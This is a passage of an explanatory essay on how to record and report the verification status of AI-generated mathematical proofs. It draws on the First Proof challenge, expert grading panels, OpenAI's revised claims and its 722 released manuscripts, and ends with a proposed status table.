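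Each change of status needs evidence that fits the new status. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) gives clear rules for this. An AI agent checks a proof one step at a time, and each step starts as "open". The agent may mark a step "verified" only after writing out the argument in full and supporting every outside result it uses. To mark a step "flawed", it must point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem that does not apply. It then rechecks the supposed error and returns the step to "open" if the objection was only a quibble about wording or convention. The agent's failure to complete a difficult step does not count as a flaw in the step.

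Sun's agent is less careful about whole proofs. It rejects a proof after five further tries without progress, even if it never found an error. In a test on 21 proofs that experts had already judged, the agent accepted none of the 10 invalid ones but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. Strict rejection is useful for an agent filtering its own work, but in a public record, a proof that the agent could not finish checking should remain unconfirmed rather than count as rejected.

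Evaluators should also re-check some of their verified successes. If they re-check only the unconfirmed ones, each review can raise the verified count but never lower it. If they change the success criterion, they should grade all the saved runs again and publish the result as a new version, because otherwise some runs will have passed under the old rule and others under the new one.

### Claims and verdicts in First Proof

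Mathematics is a good test of these rules because a proof can look convincing for weeks before somebody finds the gap. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten problems in February 2026, and the answers stayed encrypted until the deadline. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on 14 February, just after the deadline.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six of the attempts (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them. On 20 February OpenAI withdrew its claim for problem 2, based on the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, and this lowered the number to at least five.

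This was a proper revision, with a date and a reason, but not everyone reported it correctly. The Sociable wrote that Pachocki had later raised the count from five to six, when it had actually been lowered from six to five. A dated status table published next to the proofs would have made that mistake less likely.

The organisers did not grade the February solutions. Zhao and colleagues later recruited mathematicians to judge solutions from several systems without knowing which system had written each one. At least three experts assessed each problem. A solution was classed as correct or incorrect only if all its experts agreed, and inconclusive otherwise. The panel found three of OpenAI's solutions correct, four inconclusive and three incorrect.

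The panel's result fits OpenAI's revised estimate, since between three and seven of the ten solutions could be correct. It does not confirm the estimate, because the totals don't show whether the three correct solutions are among OpenAI's five. The result also warrants caution because Zhao and colleagues were comparing these solutions with those of their own system, which came first with eight correct. Another reason for caution is that they call OpenAI's system "GPT-5.2R", whereas OpenAI described it as an internal model still in training.

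According to OpenAI, the model solved problems 9 and 10 early on and at least three more as its training continued. "Five out of ten" therefore combines the work of several versions of a model. For some problems, people also chose the best of a few attempts for OpenAI to present. Even if experts eventually approve all five proofs, the count will not give the success rate of any one version. Recording the model version and the number of attempts for each proof would avoid this confusion.

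The rule for combining experts' opinions can matter a great deal, as Google's six solutions show. Feng and colleagues consulted seven experts on problem 8, and five accepted the solution. They used a majority rule and counted it as correct, with a question mark in their table. Zhao and colleagues' panel required unanimity and recorded five correct solutions and one inconclusive one. None of the seven experts found an error in the solution to problem 8, but they disagreed on whether a proof with such sketchy passages was "publishable after minor revisions".

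Google also did well to email its solutions to the organisers, with a first estimate of which were correct, before the official answers came out. The estimate is therefore dated, and nobody can later adjust it to fit the answers. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, used a simpler label. They wrote that AI had "solved" two of the problems and that the solutions were "under audit". This is an honest provisional status, though a date for the next update would have made it more useful.

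### What a planned review can achieve

The organisers fixed many of these problems in the second batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that they ran four AI systems themselves, giving the systems no human help, and had 39 solutions to grade. Thirty mathematicians reviewed the solutions, at least two for each, without knowing which system had written which. The organisers then combined the reviewers' reports into a single verdict per solution and published both the reports and the verdicts. The tests began on 28 May and the results came out on 10 June.

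Each solution received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or rejected. The first two counted as passes. The organisers told referees to treat revisions as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the error without checking the repair themselves. This test would probably have settled much of the disagreement over Google's eighth solution.

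On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, which is roughly equivalent to a partial completion with a promising approach. Seven is the right figure for a claim about what the four systems could solve between them, but not for a claim about any single system.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Reviewing the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 550 mathematicians at the second batch's ratio of 30 referees to 39 solutions, and more if the manuscripts are longer than First Proof's limit of 12 pages. Many of the results are therefore likely to remain unconfirmed for months.

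Computer-checked proofs reduce the work, but more than half of the main results have none. The Navier–Stokes case also showed that a Lean proof may not match the written proof. A public record of the manuscripts could use the following rules.

| Evidence | Status | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the proof, and an expert has confirmed that it proves the stated theorem | Theorem verified | Check whether the written proof uses the same argument |
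| Lean accepts the proof, but nobody has compared the two statements | Unconfirmed | Compare the statements |
| No Lean version, and no completed expert review | Unconfirmed | Have experts review the whole proof |
| OpenAI has revised the manuscript | Status of the new version, with its date | Check again every part that depends on the change |
| OpenAI has withdrawn the manuscript | Withdrawn, with the reason | Keep it in the list |

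OpenAI's early corrections (three withdrawals and 14 revisions) show why the last two rows are necessary. If the three withdrawn manuscripts were removed from the list, the total would fall to 719 and the collection would look more reliable than the original was. The 17 corrections amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts, but this is not an error rate, because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the collection by then. The figure will probably rise as they read more, without any change in the quality of the proofs.

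Even a complete review would not show how often the model succeeds, since OpenAI chose which results to publish. Epoch AI's report on FrontierMath Erdős, a test built on problems posed by Paul Erdős, separately counts 2 problems solved in runs with a fixed budget and 5 reportedly solved across all attempts. The first count is better for comparing models. The second is relevant to whether AI can solve such problems at all, but writers should keep the word "reportedly" until someone has checked the proofs.
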